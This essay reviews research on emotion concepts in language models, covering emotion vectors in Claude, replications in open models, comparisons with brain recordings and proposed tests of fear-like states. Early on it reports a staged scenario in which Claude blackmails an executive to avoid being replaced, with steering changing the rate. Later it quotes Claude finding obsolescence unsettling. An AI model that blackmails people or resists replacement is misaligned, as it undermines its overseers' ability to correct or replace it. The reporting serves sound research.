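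The vectors influence Claude's choices, but it is less clear how. The researchers added the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity, which may have changed what the model took the activity to be, much as describing it as blissful in the prompt would. A mood would instead affect how Claude weighed both options. The steering was also strong, at half the typical size of the activations in those layers.

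In a staged scenario, Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Much gentler steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

### The emotion of the moment

Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the words the model is processing or about to write. Unlike human emotions, they don't belong to anyone and don't persist.

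Sofroniew and colleagues wrote user messages that called for a reply in a different tone, such as an excited announcement that the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activity just before the reply. The activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content, with a correlation of 0.87. If a text mentions a calm friend and later refers to the friend as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at "her" in the later layers.

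The researchers also extracted vectors from dialogues. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's in nearly perpendicular directions. It used the same two sets of directions whether the current speaker was the human or the assistant, and when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no emotion representation used only for Claude itself. One would expect this of a system that learned to track the moods of writers and characters in order to predict them.

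A lasting state might still exist in a form the vectors miss, so the researchers searched for one directly. They gave each character one of 15 emotions and varied whether the character expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. A classifier trained on the activations correctly identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the condition, compared with about 7% for guessing. It did worst when the character discussed a neutral topic, the condition where a lasting mood would be most distinctive. It also failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues, and they conclude that any lasting state is either encoded non-linearly or stored implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens.

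The model learns most of this structure during pretraining. The vectors' responses before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training mainly shifted the assistant towards brooding and reflective emotions and away from playful and exuberant ones.

### Smaller models

Other researchers have found similar representations in models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma that has had no post-training. The "nervous" vector favoured "anxiety" and "nervousness", as expected, but the results were noisier than Claude's. For example, the words most favoured by the "loving" vector included "goofy" as well as "tenderness".

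In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find emotion features in a Gemma and a Llama model. The features predicted people's valence and arousal ratings of words in English and Chinese, and steering the models with them changed the emotional tone of their output.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had three open models name the emotion in Reddit comments. They then mapped the emotions by how easily a classifier could distinguish them using the models' activations. The maps formed a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Human ratings form a similar V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to have high arousal. However, the maps use only the 14% to 21% of comments for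 which the models named the right emotion, which probably makes the geometry look tidier than it is.

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found that steering worked in all nine models tested, even one with 124 million weights. In 37 of 40 cases, an independent classifier detected the intended change in the text. But opposite emotions never had opposed vectors, which seems to conflict with the result for Claude. The lowest cosine similarity Jeong found between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

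The baseline may explain much of this difference. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. If you subtract the average of a set of vectors from each of them, the results add up to zero, so some must point in opposing directions. Suppose that neutral text in the invented example above averages (1, 0, 1). With Jeong's baseline, the vector for "happy" is (4, 3, 1) and the vector for "sad" is (4, −3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.23, although the two emotions are exact opposites in the table, because both vectors still contain what all emotional text has in common. Small models may well represent valence less clearly than Claude, but to find out, researchers would need to use the same baseline for both.

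Together, these studies support the claim that language models represent emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) assesses this claim against four standards that philosophers have proposed for representations in language models. The evidence is strongest for use, since changing the representations changes behaviour. It is partial for coherence, because nobody has systematically tested whether the representations persist when text is rephrased. It doesn't yet establish the third standard, that a single method of reading the representations works across subject areas. The fourth, accuracy, has no direct counterpart for emotions, because fear can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation but not true or false.

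### Comparisons with brain recordings

If a model's emotion space also matched brain activity, the resemblance might go beyond knowledge of how people use emotion words. Two of the studies that looked for such a match used the same EEG data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 123 people watching 28 emotional video clips.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, made a valence axis from the activations of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as it read nine emotional stories and paraphrases of them. They placed a written description of each clip on this axis, then used ridge regression to predict the clip's position from EEG averaged over all viewers. For comparison, they ran the same regression on other targets, including an axis from the text half of CLIP, a network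 that matches pictures with captions.

| What the EEG had to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Position on Qwen3-4B's valence axis | 0.80 |
| Position on CLIP's valence axis | 0.87 |
| People's ratings of valence | 0.86 |
| Position along a random direction | 0.07 |

The language model's axis matched the EEG no better than people's ratings of how pleasant the clips were. Both the EEG and the model's representations of the clip descriptions contain information about valence, so they would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. The result also depends on a few extreme clips. At the electrode and frequency with the strongest signal, the correlation was 0.87 for the nine clips that evoked anger, amusement or tenderness and −0.02 for the other 19. The signal was strongest over the visual areas at the back of the head, so it may partly reflect what the clips looked like. The model's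 representation of arousal did not correlate with the EEG.

Choi and Weber found their V shape in these recordings too, but they say this isn't evidence of a shared encoding. A V would appear in any system that separates pleasant from unpleasant material and both from neutral material.

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, used fMRI recordings of five people who watched 2,180 emotional videos. They had models pick the odd one out of three videos, millions of times, and used the answers to build a 30-dimensional emotion space for each model. The space from a model given the videos matched brain activity better than the space from a text-only model given captions, and better than spaces built from people's ratings.

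It is surprising that a model could beat human ratings, but the comparison was uneven. Du and colleagues simulated people's choices from existing ratings instead of having people do the odd-one-out task. The model that was given the videos also had access to colours, faces and movement, and parts of the visual cortex were among the areas where it did best. A vision model with no information about emotion would be a good control. The study also derived the spaces from the models' answers, not their activations, so it can't show that anything inside a model works as the brain does. The result is mildly discouraging for models that learn only from text, since language alone produced the poorer match.

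None of these comparisons tests how the brain's emotion circuits adjust the body. They add little evidence that models represent emotion concepts, and almost none that models have states that function as emotions.

### Must an emotion vary from one occasion to the next?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two functions: to interpret situations and to reorganise how we respond to them. The interpretation, known as appraisal, depends on the person. A job offer abroad may frighten someone who doubts they could cope and excite someone who is bored at home. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar when it assesses a conversation.

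One objection to treating consistent vectors in language models as evidence of emotions comes from brain imaging research. A meta-analysis of hundreds of imaging studies found that individual emotions don't consistently activate their own brain regions. Later work found that brain patterns for the same emotion vary between people and occasions. If human fear has no uniform pattern in the brain, a fixed fear vector in a model looks more like knowledge of what fear is than like fear itself.

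The contrast is weaker than it seems. Each of Claude's vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, which gives a single vector no matter how much the stories differ. To learn whether fear is uniform in Claude, researchers would have to measure how much the activations for individual stories vary around that average. Claude also doesn't have separate regions for different emotions, because all 171 vectors are directions in the same activations. A study that looked for the part of a layer responsible for fear might find no part specific to fear there either.

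Goldenberg and Gross are probably right that the vectors represent concepts, but a better reason to think so is that Claude uses the same vectors for its own replies, its users and fictional characters. People likewise apply their knowledge of fear to anyone who is afraid, even when they are not afraid themselves.

### Attention, speed and motivation

Their other objection is that Claude shows nothing comparable to the effects emotions have on the rest of the mind. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and biases what a person remembers. Anger makes people more likely to confront someone. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the emotion. They argue that every forward pass in Claude has the same structure, and that an emotion vector influences the output just as any other feature of the context does.

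A single pass through a language model takes the same number of steps for a bomb threat as for a recipe, so an emotion couldn't make it faster. But a model that reasons in writing can decide more quickly by writing less before it answers. Researchers could measure whether an active "afraid" vector shortens this reasoning.

Their claim that fear does not narrow a model's attention goes beyond the evidence. Anything that changes the residual stream can also change where the attention heads attend, so an active fear vector might concentrate them on the threatening parts of a text. Sofroniew and colleagues studied what Claude wrote and chose, not where its heads attended, so we don't yet know whether this happens.

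The evidence on motivation is mixed. Steering changed which activities Claude chose, but perhaps only by changing how it understood them.

The hardest objection to answer is that emotion vectors work like any other feature. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their method could extract many other concepts, such as hunger or physical soreness, and they don't claim that emotion concepts have a special status. If emotions reorganise processing, their vectors should change several things at once, including attention, length of reasoning and willingness to take risks. They should also do so more than equally strong vectors for other concepts, but no one has yet made that comparison.

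Whether Claude has states that function as emotions depends on how strictly one defines that function. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and that depend on abstract representations of emotion concepts. Their steering experiments support the claim that Claude has these. Goldenberg and Gross require a sustained reorganisation across several systems, which the evidence doesn't show. They don't require a brain, though, and point out that a group of people under threat can show collective fear, with narrower attention and faster decisions, although no single body contains it.

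### Can attention replace a lasting mood?

A person who has just received bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In some brain circuits, this persistence has a known physical basis. Zare cites an experiment on the hypothalamus in which stimulating neurons in a particular pattern produced a lasting change in an emotional state, while the effects of other patterns faded.

A transformer doesn't sustain a state in this way, but it can retrieve information from earlier tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" vector differed only slightly between the two versions while Claude read about the party, but it differed sharply just before the reply. The information about the marriage had remained available,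 and the model used it when it was about to respond. The researchers suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in a system that can retrieve earlier information when needed.

This is a reasonable reply if an emotion only has to let earlier events influence later behaviour. But human moods also affect behaviour unrelated to what caused them. Someone who has been stuck in traffic may be short with a colleague. Attention heads have learned to retrieve what helps predict the text, which may not include an earlier upset when the task is unrelated. Moods also fade, whereas a user's angry message remains in the context unchanged.

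One could give a model an upsetting conversation followed by an unrelated task, and see whether the conversation changes how the model does the task. If there is a difference, and it disappears when the attention heads are blocked from reading the conversation, then retrieving the conversation has the kind of effect a mood would have. This result would still leave some doubt, because the model might only be writing an upset character. People's moods last, so a model that predicts people well should predict that an upset character will stay upset.

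### Emotions without a body

Some theories of emotion would answer this question without an experiment. William James argued in the 1880s that fear is our perception of bodily changes such as trembling, not their cause. If he was right about emotions, a model with no body has none, however well it represents them. The body also matters in the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that the brain uses learned concepts to make sense of sensations from inside the body. A language model has concepts of this kind but no bodily sensations to apply them to.

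Other theorists don't consider the body essential. Goldenberg and Gross say that the lack of a racing heart or a facial expression doesn't rule out emotion in a model. Zare takes a position in between, that an emotion needs something to be at stake for the system itself, but the stakes don't have to be biological. A robot's falling battery charge would qualify if the robot monitored it and changed its behaviour in response. A written statement that the battery is low would not qualify, because a model can ignore or contradict it, whereas a robot stops working when its battery runs out.

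Claude sometimes faces a limit of roughly this kind, because its work stops when its token budget runs out. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. But people also write desperately about deadlines, so Claude could have learned the association from their writing.

Human text already contains a rich structure of emotion concepts, and a model trained on it may inherit that structure without having any emotions of its own. Zare's main demand is therefore for evidence of a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that human concepts can't fully explain. Circumstances seem to matter more than history, because Zare accepts that simple robots can have emotional states without any memory of their past. But Zare considers history essential for shame or lasting gratitude,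 which depend on remembering what one did or received.

No experiment so far meets this demand. The "frustrated" vector became active when Claude was using a program that didn't respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector when the program's interface froze. These were Claude's own circumstances rather than a character's, but a person in the same position would be frustrated too, so learning from human text could alone account for the reaction. A more informative test would use a case where human text predicts one emotion and the model's own circumstances predict another. In the programming session, for example, researchers could give Claude a false count of the tokens it has used. They could then check whether the "desperate" vector follows the false count, which would mean it responds to the description, or the real count, which would mean it responds to Claude's actual situation.

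### What reports of feeling are worth

None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so explicitly about their own. Every result in this section could be the same whether or not the model experiences anything.

Asking a model how it feels doesn't tell us much about whether it has emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop running it. Before post-training, its answer was that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. Afterwards, its answer was that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Post-training had also made the "brooding" vector much more active. The answer and the internal representation changed in the same direction, which suggests that such reports have some connection to what happens inside the model.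 But Anthropic's training changed both, and it could presumably have pushed both towards cheerfulness instead.

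## How could a test tell a brain-like mechanism from an imitation?

Many of the positive findings about brain-like parts in language models would be fairly likely even if the models only imitated people. Such findings should change our beliefs very little, as some invented numbers make clear. Suppose that before an experiment you give a 0.3 chance to the hypothesis that a model and the brain share a mechanism, and a 0.7 chance to imitation. The experiment then finds the resemblance the researchers predicted. If this result had a probability of 0.8 under a shared mechanism and 0.6 under imitation, the new probability of a shared mechanism is

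$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = 0.36 .$$

If imitation had only a 0.1 chance of producing the result, the new probability of a brain-like mechanism is 0.77. The table also shows the probability if the experiment doesn't find the resemblance.

| Chance that imitation produces the result | Shared mechanism, if the result occurs | Shared mechanism, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
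| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

Repeating a weak experiment five times would raise the probability of a brain-like mechanism from 0.3 to 0.64 if the results were independent. Brain scores that all benefit from sentence length aren't independent, because an imitation that gets one high score will probably get the others too. Five such scores would therefore raise the probability by less.

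### Would current methods recognise the right answer?

Nobody knows these probabilities for the brain, but researchers can estimate similar ones for networks they understand. In a model-recovery study, a known network stands in for the brain. Researchers compare several candidate models with it and check whether their method identifies the right one.

*System identification of neural systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether comparison methods could identify the design of a known network from its activity, using six image-recognition networks. Conditions were much better than any brain scanner offers, because the recorded activity contained no noise and one candidate always had the same design as the target, usually trained from a different random start. Regression gave the right design the highest score for most layers, but it matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback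 loops, to a network with loops. A neuroscientist who treated ResNet18 as an unknown brain could therefore have wrongly concluded that it contained loops. A similarity measure closely related to RSA always ranked the right design first, though sometimes by a small margin.

Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, predicted recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Even a network with exactly the right design might therefore score no higher than today's models.

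In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to simulate human judgements, adding noise to make them as variable as people's, and tested which of the 20 models best predicted them. The model that had generated the judgements predicted them best less than 80% of the time, even with 4.2 million judgements to learn from, and less than half the time with 100,000. Picking a model at random would be right 5% of the time. With ten more candidate models, the highest rate fell to about 70%.

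Much of the confusion came from the fitting, which could reweight and mix each model's features to match the judgements. Models that changed a lot during fitting were especially hard to identify. Giving the models less freedom made the right one easier to find but lowered the average accuracy of the predictions. Researchers who choose the method with the most accurate predictions may therefore choose one that is bad at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan recommend using stimuli on which the models disagree. They also note that they simulated choices, not brain recordings, and that in a real experiment none of the candidate models is the brain itself.

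### Comparing patterns across brain regions

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard than a high ranking. Under this test, a model's behaviour and internal representations should both match the brain's as closely as biological measurements allow. In practice, a model should resemble a person's brain as much as another person's brain does.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied this standard to 47 vision models, using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. With regression, the best models predicted activity in most visual regions at least as well as another person's brain did. Very different models also scored nearly the same.

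They therefore added a test of how a region relates to other regions. Activity in one person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, resembles activity in another person's V1 most closely, nearby areas somewhat less, and distant areas less again. A model of V1 should reproduce this alignment pattern. In the following invented example, two models match V1 equally well:

| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
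|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.22 |

Model B may be useful for predicting V1, but it matches MT, a motion-sensitive area, even better. It probably contains a rich mixture of visual features rather than the specific ones V1 computes.

In the real data, the patterns were very consistent from person to person, but no model matched a person's patterns as closely as other people's brains did. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest overall scores but did poorly on the patterns of most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough to identify a good predictive tool, but that claims about a shared computation need stronger evidence.

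These three studies used vision models, so their figures may not apply to language. But researchers compare language models with the brain using the same kinds of regression and RSA, and they could run model-recovery and alignment-pattern tests on language regions.

### Finding mechanisms that aren't there

A good method should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis involved so many statistical tests, with no correction for their number, that some came out positive by chance.

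*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from trained transformers and from ones with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of features got similar scores for how easy they were to explain.

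Correcting for the number of tests solves only the simplest cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks that should lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights, copies with one block reset, or partly trained versions. If an apparent emotion circuit is just as clear in a random network, the model can't have learned it from text.

### Seven steps

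A test that could separate a brain-like mechanism from an imitation needs at least the following steps:

1. Name the part of the model, and a theory of the brain that makes a distinctive prediction about it.
2. State the best rival explanation, and find a case where it predicts something else.
3. Write down in advance which results would count against the hypothesis.
4. Try the method on networks with known mechanisms.
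5. Intervene on the proposed mechanism inside the language model.
6. Repeat the analysis on untrained models and on models trained on altered text.
7. Use the model to predict new brain data.

Gong's N-back study applied steps 2 and 5 to a human-like memory error. Causal abstraction gives a precise standard for step 5. Psychologists adopted step 3, known as preregistration, after false positives spread through their field. It is just as important here, because anyone who searches a model's layers and directions for long enough will find one that behaves roughly as predicted.

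### What a fear-like state should do

Fear is a useful example because neuroscientists have specific ideas about what it does. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) treats emotions as functional states and leaves aside whether an animal consciously feels them. On this account, an emotion can be weak or strong and lasts for a while. Many signs of danger lead to one central state, which coordinates many responses. In vertebrates, these routes converge at the periaqueductal grey, a structure deep in the brain that coordinates changes in breathing and heart rate with freezing or fleeing. A reflex links a particular trigger to a particular movement without a central state in between.

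An experiment with puffs of air provides a more distinctive prediction. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (2025), Kauvar, Richman and colleagues directed the puffs at people's eyes. People blinked at once, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer, and described the puffs as unpleasant. Electrodes in hospital patients' brains recorded a signal that spread quickly across the brain, followed by more persistent activity. The drug ketamine reduced the persistent activity and the longer eye closure, and removed most of the unpleasantness. On ketamine, people still blinked and still knew the puffs had happened.

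Mice showed a similar pattern. Their longer eye closure built up over repeated puffs and faded slowly afterwards. The puffs also made them seek rewards less for a while. So an emotional response outlasts its cause, affects other behaviour, and can disappear while the immediate reaction remains.

Fear also changes as a threat gets closer. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* describes a continuum from a risky place with no threat in sight to an actual attack. In one experiment reviewed in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, people fled from a virtual predator that could give them electric shocks. When it came close, activity in the prefrontal cortex fell and the periaqueductal grey became active. A fear-like state should therefore grow stronger as a threat approaches and also switch a system from planning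 to fast defence.

### The test, worked through

The hypothesis is that a language model has a fear-like state that many kinds of threat activate, that carries over to unrelated tasks, and that researchers can remove without stopping the model from recognising danger. The rival explanation is that the model has a concept of fear, uses the earlier description of the threat whenever this helps to predict the text, and writes what a frightened person would write. Existing experiments, which steer models with emotion vectors, are consistent with both explanations.

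Suppose a model is managing files when it gets a message that an intruder is deleting them, and later another that the intruder has gone. After 300 words about something else, the model gets an unrelated task, such as choosing between a safe and a risky plan for a garden. Researchers measure how cautious it is, how strongly its attention heads attend to any alarming words, and how long it reasons before answering. They repeat this with other threats and tasks.

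Extra caution alone wouldn't distinguish the hypotheses, because the model might only be writing a nervous character. To find out how the effect reaches the later task, the researchers can block the model's attention to the messages about the intruder once the garden task begins. The caution should disappear if it depends on attending directly to those messages, but remain if the activations from the 300 words in between carry a state forward.

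Before trusting this method, the researchers should try it on small transformers built to work one way or the other. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, offer a way to build them. They trained 86 transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded a network when the swap had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They also penalised it if swaps in any other part changed the answer. They used 16 of these networks to show that one method for finding circuits was better than another, which earlier comparisons had left unclear.

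To test the method on fear, researchers could train ten small networks that carry a threat signal forward and ten that look it up again for each task. Someone who doesn't know which is which would then apply the method. If it detected a carried state in eight of the ten networks that have one and in one of the ten that don't, those rates would be rough estimates of the 0.8 and 0.1 in the opening example. They would be only rough because a large language model might imitate fear in a way that none of the small networks does.

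In the language model, the researchers would transplant the proposed state from a threatening conversation into a calm one. This should change caution, attention and length of reasoning together, and change them more than transplanting an equally strong state for another concept, such as hunger, would. They would also remove the state after the threat. By analogy with ketamine, the model should then stop being unusually cautious about the garden but still answer correctly that the intruder was dangerous.

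Training models on altered text would help show where the effects come from. Ordinary text contains both descriptions of fear, such as "panic made him careless", and the words of frightened people, such as transcripts of emergency calls. Researchers could train small models on text in which the descriptions are changed to say that fear makes people patient and thorough, while the frightened people's own words are left alone. After a threat, a model should then become patient if it learned from the descriptions, but still become hasty if it learned from how fear affects people's language. Novels mix the two kinds of evidence, so the editing would be difficult and the result probably less clear-cut.

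Finally, new volunteers would listen to stories in which a danger passes and a neutral scene follows. The model's carried-over state should predict how long brain activity persists after each danger. It should predict this better than speech loudness, sentence length or ratings of how frightening the story is.

The researchers should write down in advance what each outcome would mean:

| Outcome | What it would mean |
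|---|---|
| The method can't tell the two kinds of small network apart | The test can't answer the question, whatever it finds in the language model |
| The same "fear state" appears in untrained models | The state is an artefact of the method |
| Transplanting the state changes the model's wording but not its choices, attention or reasoning | The model represents the concept of fear |
| A threat affects later tasks, but not when the model can't look back at it | The model retrieves the threat when needed, which does part of the job of a lasting state by another mechanism |
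| The effects persist without looking back, but become patient in models trained on false descriptions | The model has a lasting state that imitates what people say about fear |
| The effects persist, stay hasty despite the false descriptions, and disappear without loss of danger recognition when researchers remove the state | The model has a state that functions much as fear does |
| All of the above row, and the state also predicts persistent brain activity in new people | The model and the brain probably share part of a mechanism |

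Even the last outcome would not show whether the model feels afraid. It would also apply only to how fear persists and spreads, not to how a heartbeat is controlled.

### Training models on brain recordings

Researchers can also make a model more brain-like and see what changes. This method, brain-tuning, continues a model's training with brain recordings as the target. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Toneva argues for treating AI models the way biologists treat mice or fruit flies, as complex systems that researchers can alter and study even though nobody designed them to test a theory.

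Toneva's example of why this is necessary is that text models can predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they were never trained on speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that represents word length can predict some of the response to sound. When Toneva's group removed information about word length from a model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

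Most brain-tuning so far has used speech models, which take in sound instead of text. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned two such models on fMRI recordings of three people listening to stories. For people outside that group, the tuned models needed about a fifth as much data to match the original models' best brain alignment. With all the data, the tuned models' alignment was up to 50% higher than the original models'.

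For comparison, Moussa and Toneva trained some copies on the same audio without brain data and others on a language model's activations. With more tuning data, neither kind gained brain alignment as the brain-tuned models did. But on tests of speech sounds and sentence types, the brain-tuned models eventually only matched the copies trained on a language model's activations. For those abilities, brain recordings seem to add no benefit beyond what a language model's activations provide.

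The benefits can carry over to other kinds of recording. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, tuned a speech model on fMRI images taken every two seconds. This improved its predictions of fast electrical recordings from nine other people listening to a different programme. Errors fell by only 1.2% for slow fluctuations and 0.6% for those too fast for fMRI to register. But predicting recordings of a new type, from new people hearing new speech, is harder than predicting responses to held-out sentences from the same experiment.

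Tuning a language model on brain recordings can show what the recordings contain that text doesn't, but not whether training on text alone produces brain-like parts, because the tuning may have produced them. Researchers could tune some copies of a model on recordings of people hearing frightening stories, and others on the same recordings in scrambled order, the control Merlin and Toneva used for their brain-misaligned models. A third group would learn to predict people's ratings of how frightening each passage was. If only the copies tuned on the unscrambled recordings developed a state that carries over to unrelated tasks, the recordings would contain information about fear that the original training hadn't conveyed. If training on the ratings worked as well, the recordings would add little beyond how frightening people found the stories.

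### What researchers can't do yet

The biggest limitation is what researchers can do to a human brain. They can copy a state from one run of a language model into another, at any layer and thousands of times, but they can't take the activity that represents fear from a person's brain and reinsert it later. Ketamine is a crude substitute because it changes activity across the brain rather than a single variable. Researchers can check whether removing a state from a model and giving people ketamine leave the same abilities intact, but this is a much weaker comparison than swapping the same variable in both.

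Recordings from inside the human brain are also scarce. Surgeons implant electrodes only for medical reasons, place them where the patient's condition requires, and usually remove them within days. In the experiment with air puffs, 14 patients completed the full procedure and 7 met the criteria for inclusion. The fast recordings that Vaidya and colleagues used cover only 30 minutes of listening. A study of fear would need patients who have electrodes in particular deep regions and can listen to many stories, so finding enough of them might take years.

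Training small models on altered text is feasible, but training the largest ones this way is very expensive, and a small model may never develop the state being tested for. Outsiders cannot intervene on a closed model's activations unless its developer gives them access.

Researchers can intervene more precisely in animal brains than in human ones. Kauvar and colleagues inhibited the part of the mouse thalamus that relays touch from the eye to the cortex, which reduced the longer eye closure relative to the reflexive blink. But a mouse can't follow a story about an intruder, so researchers can't test it with the same input they give a language model.
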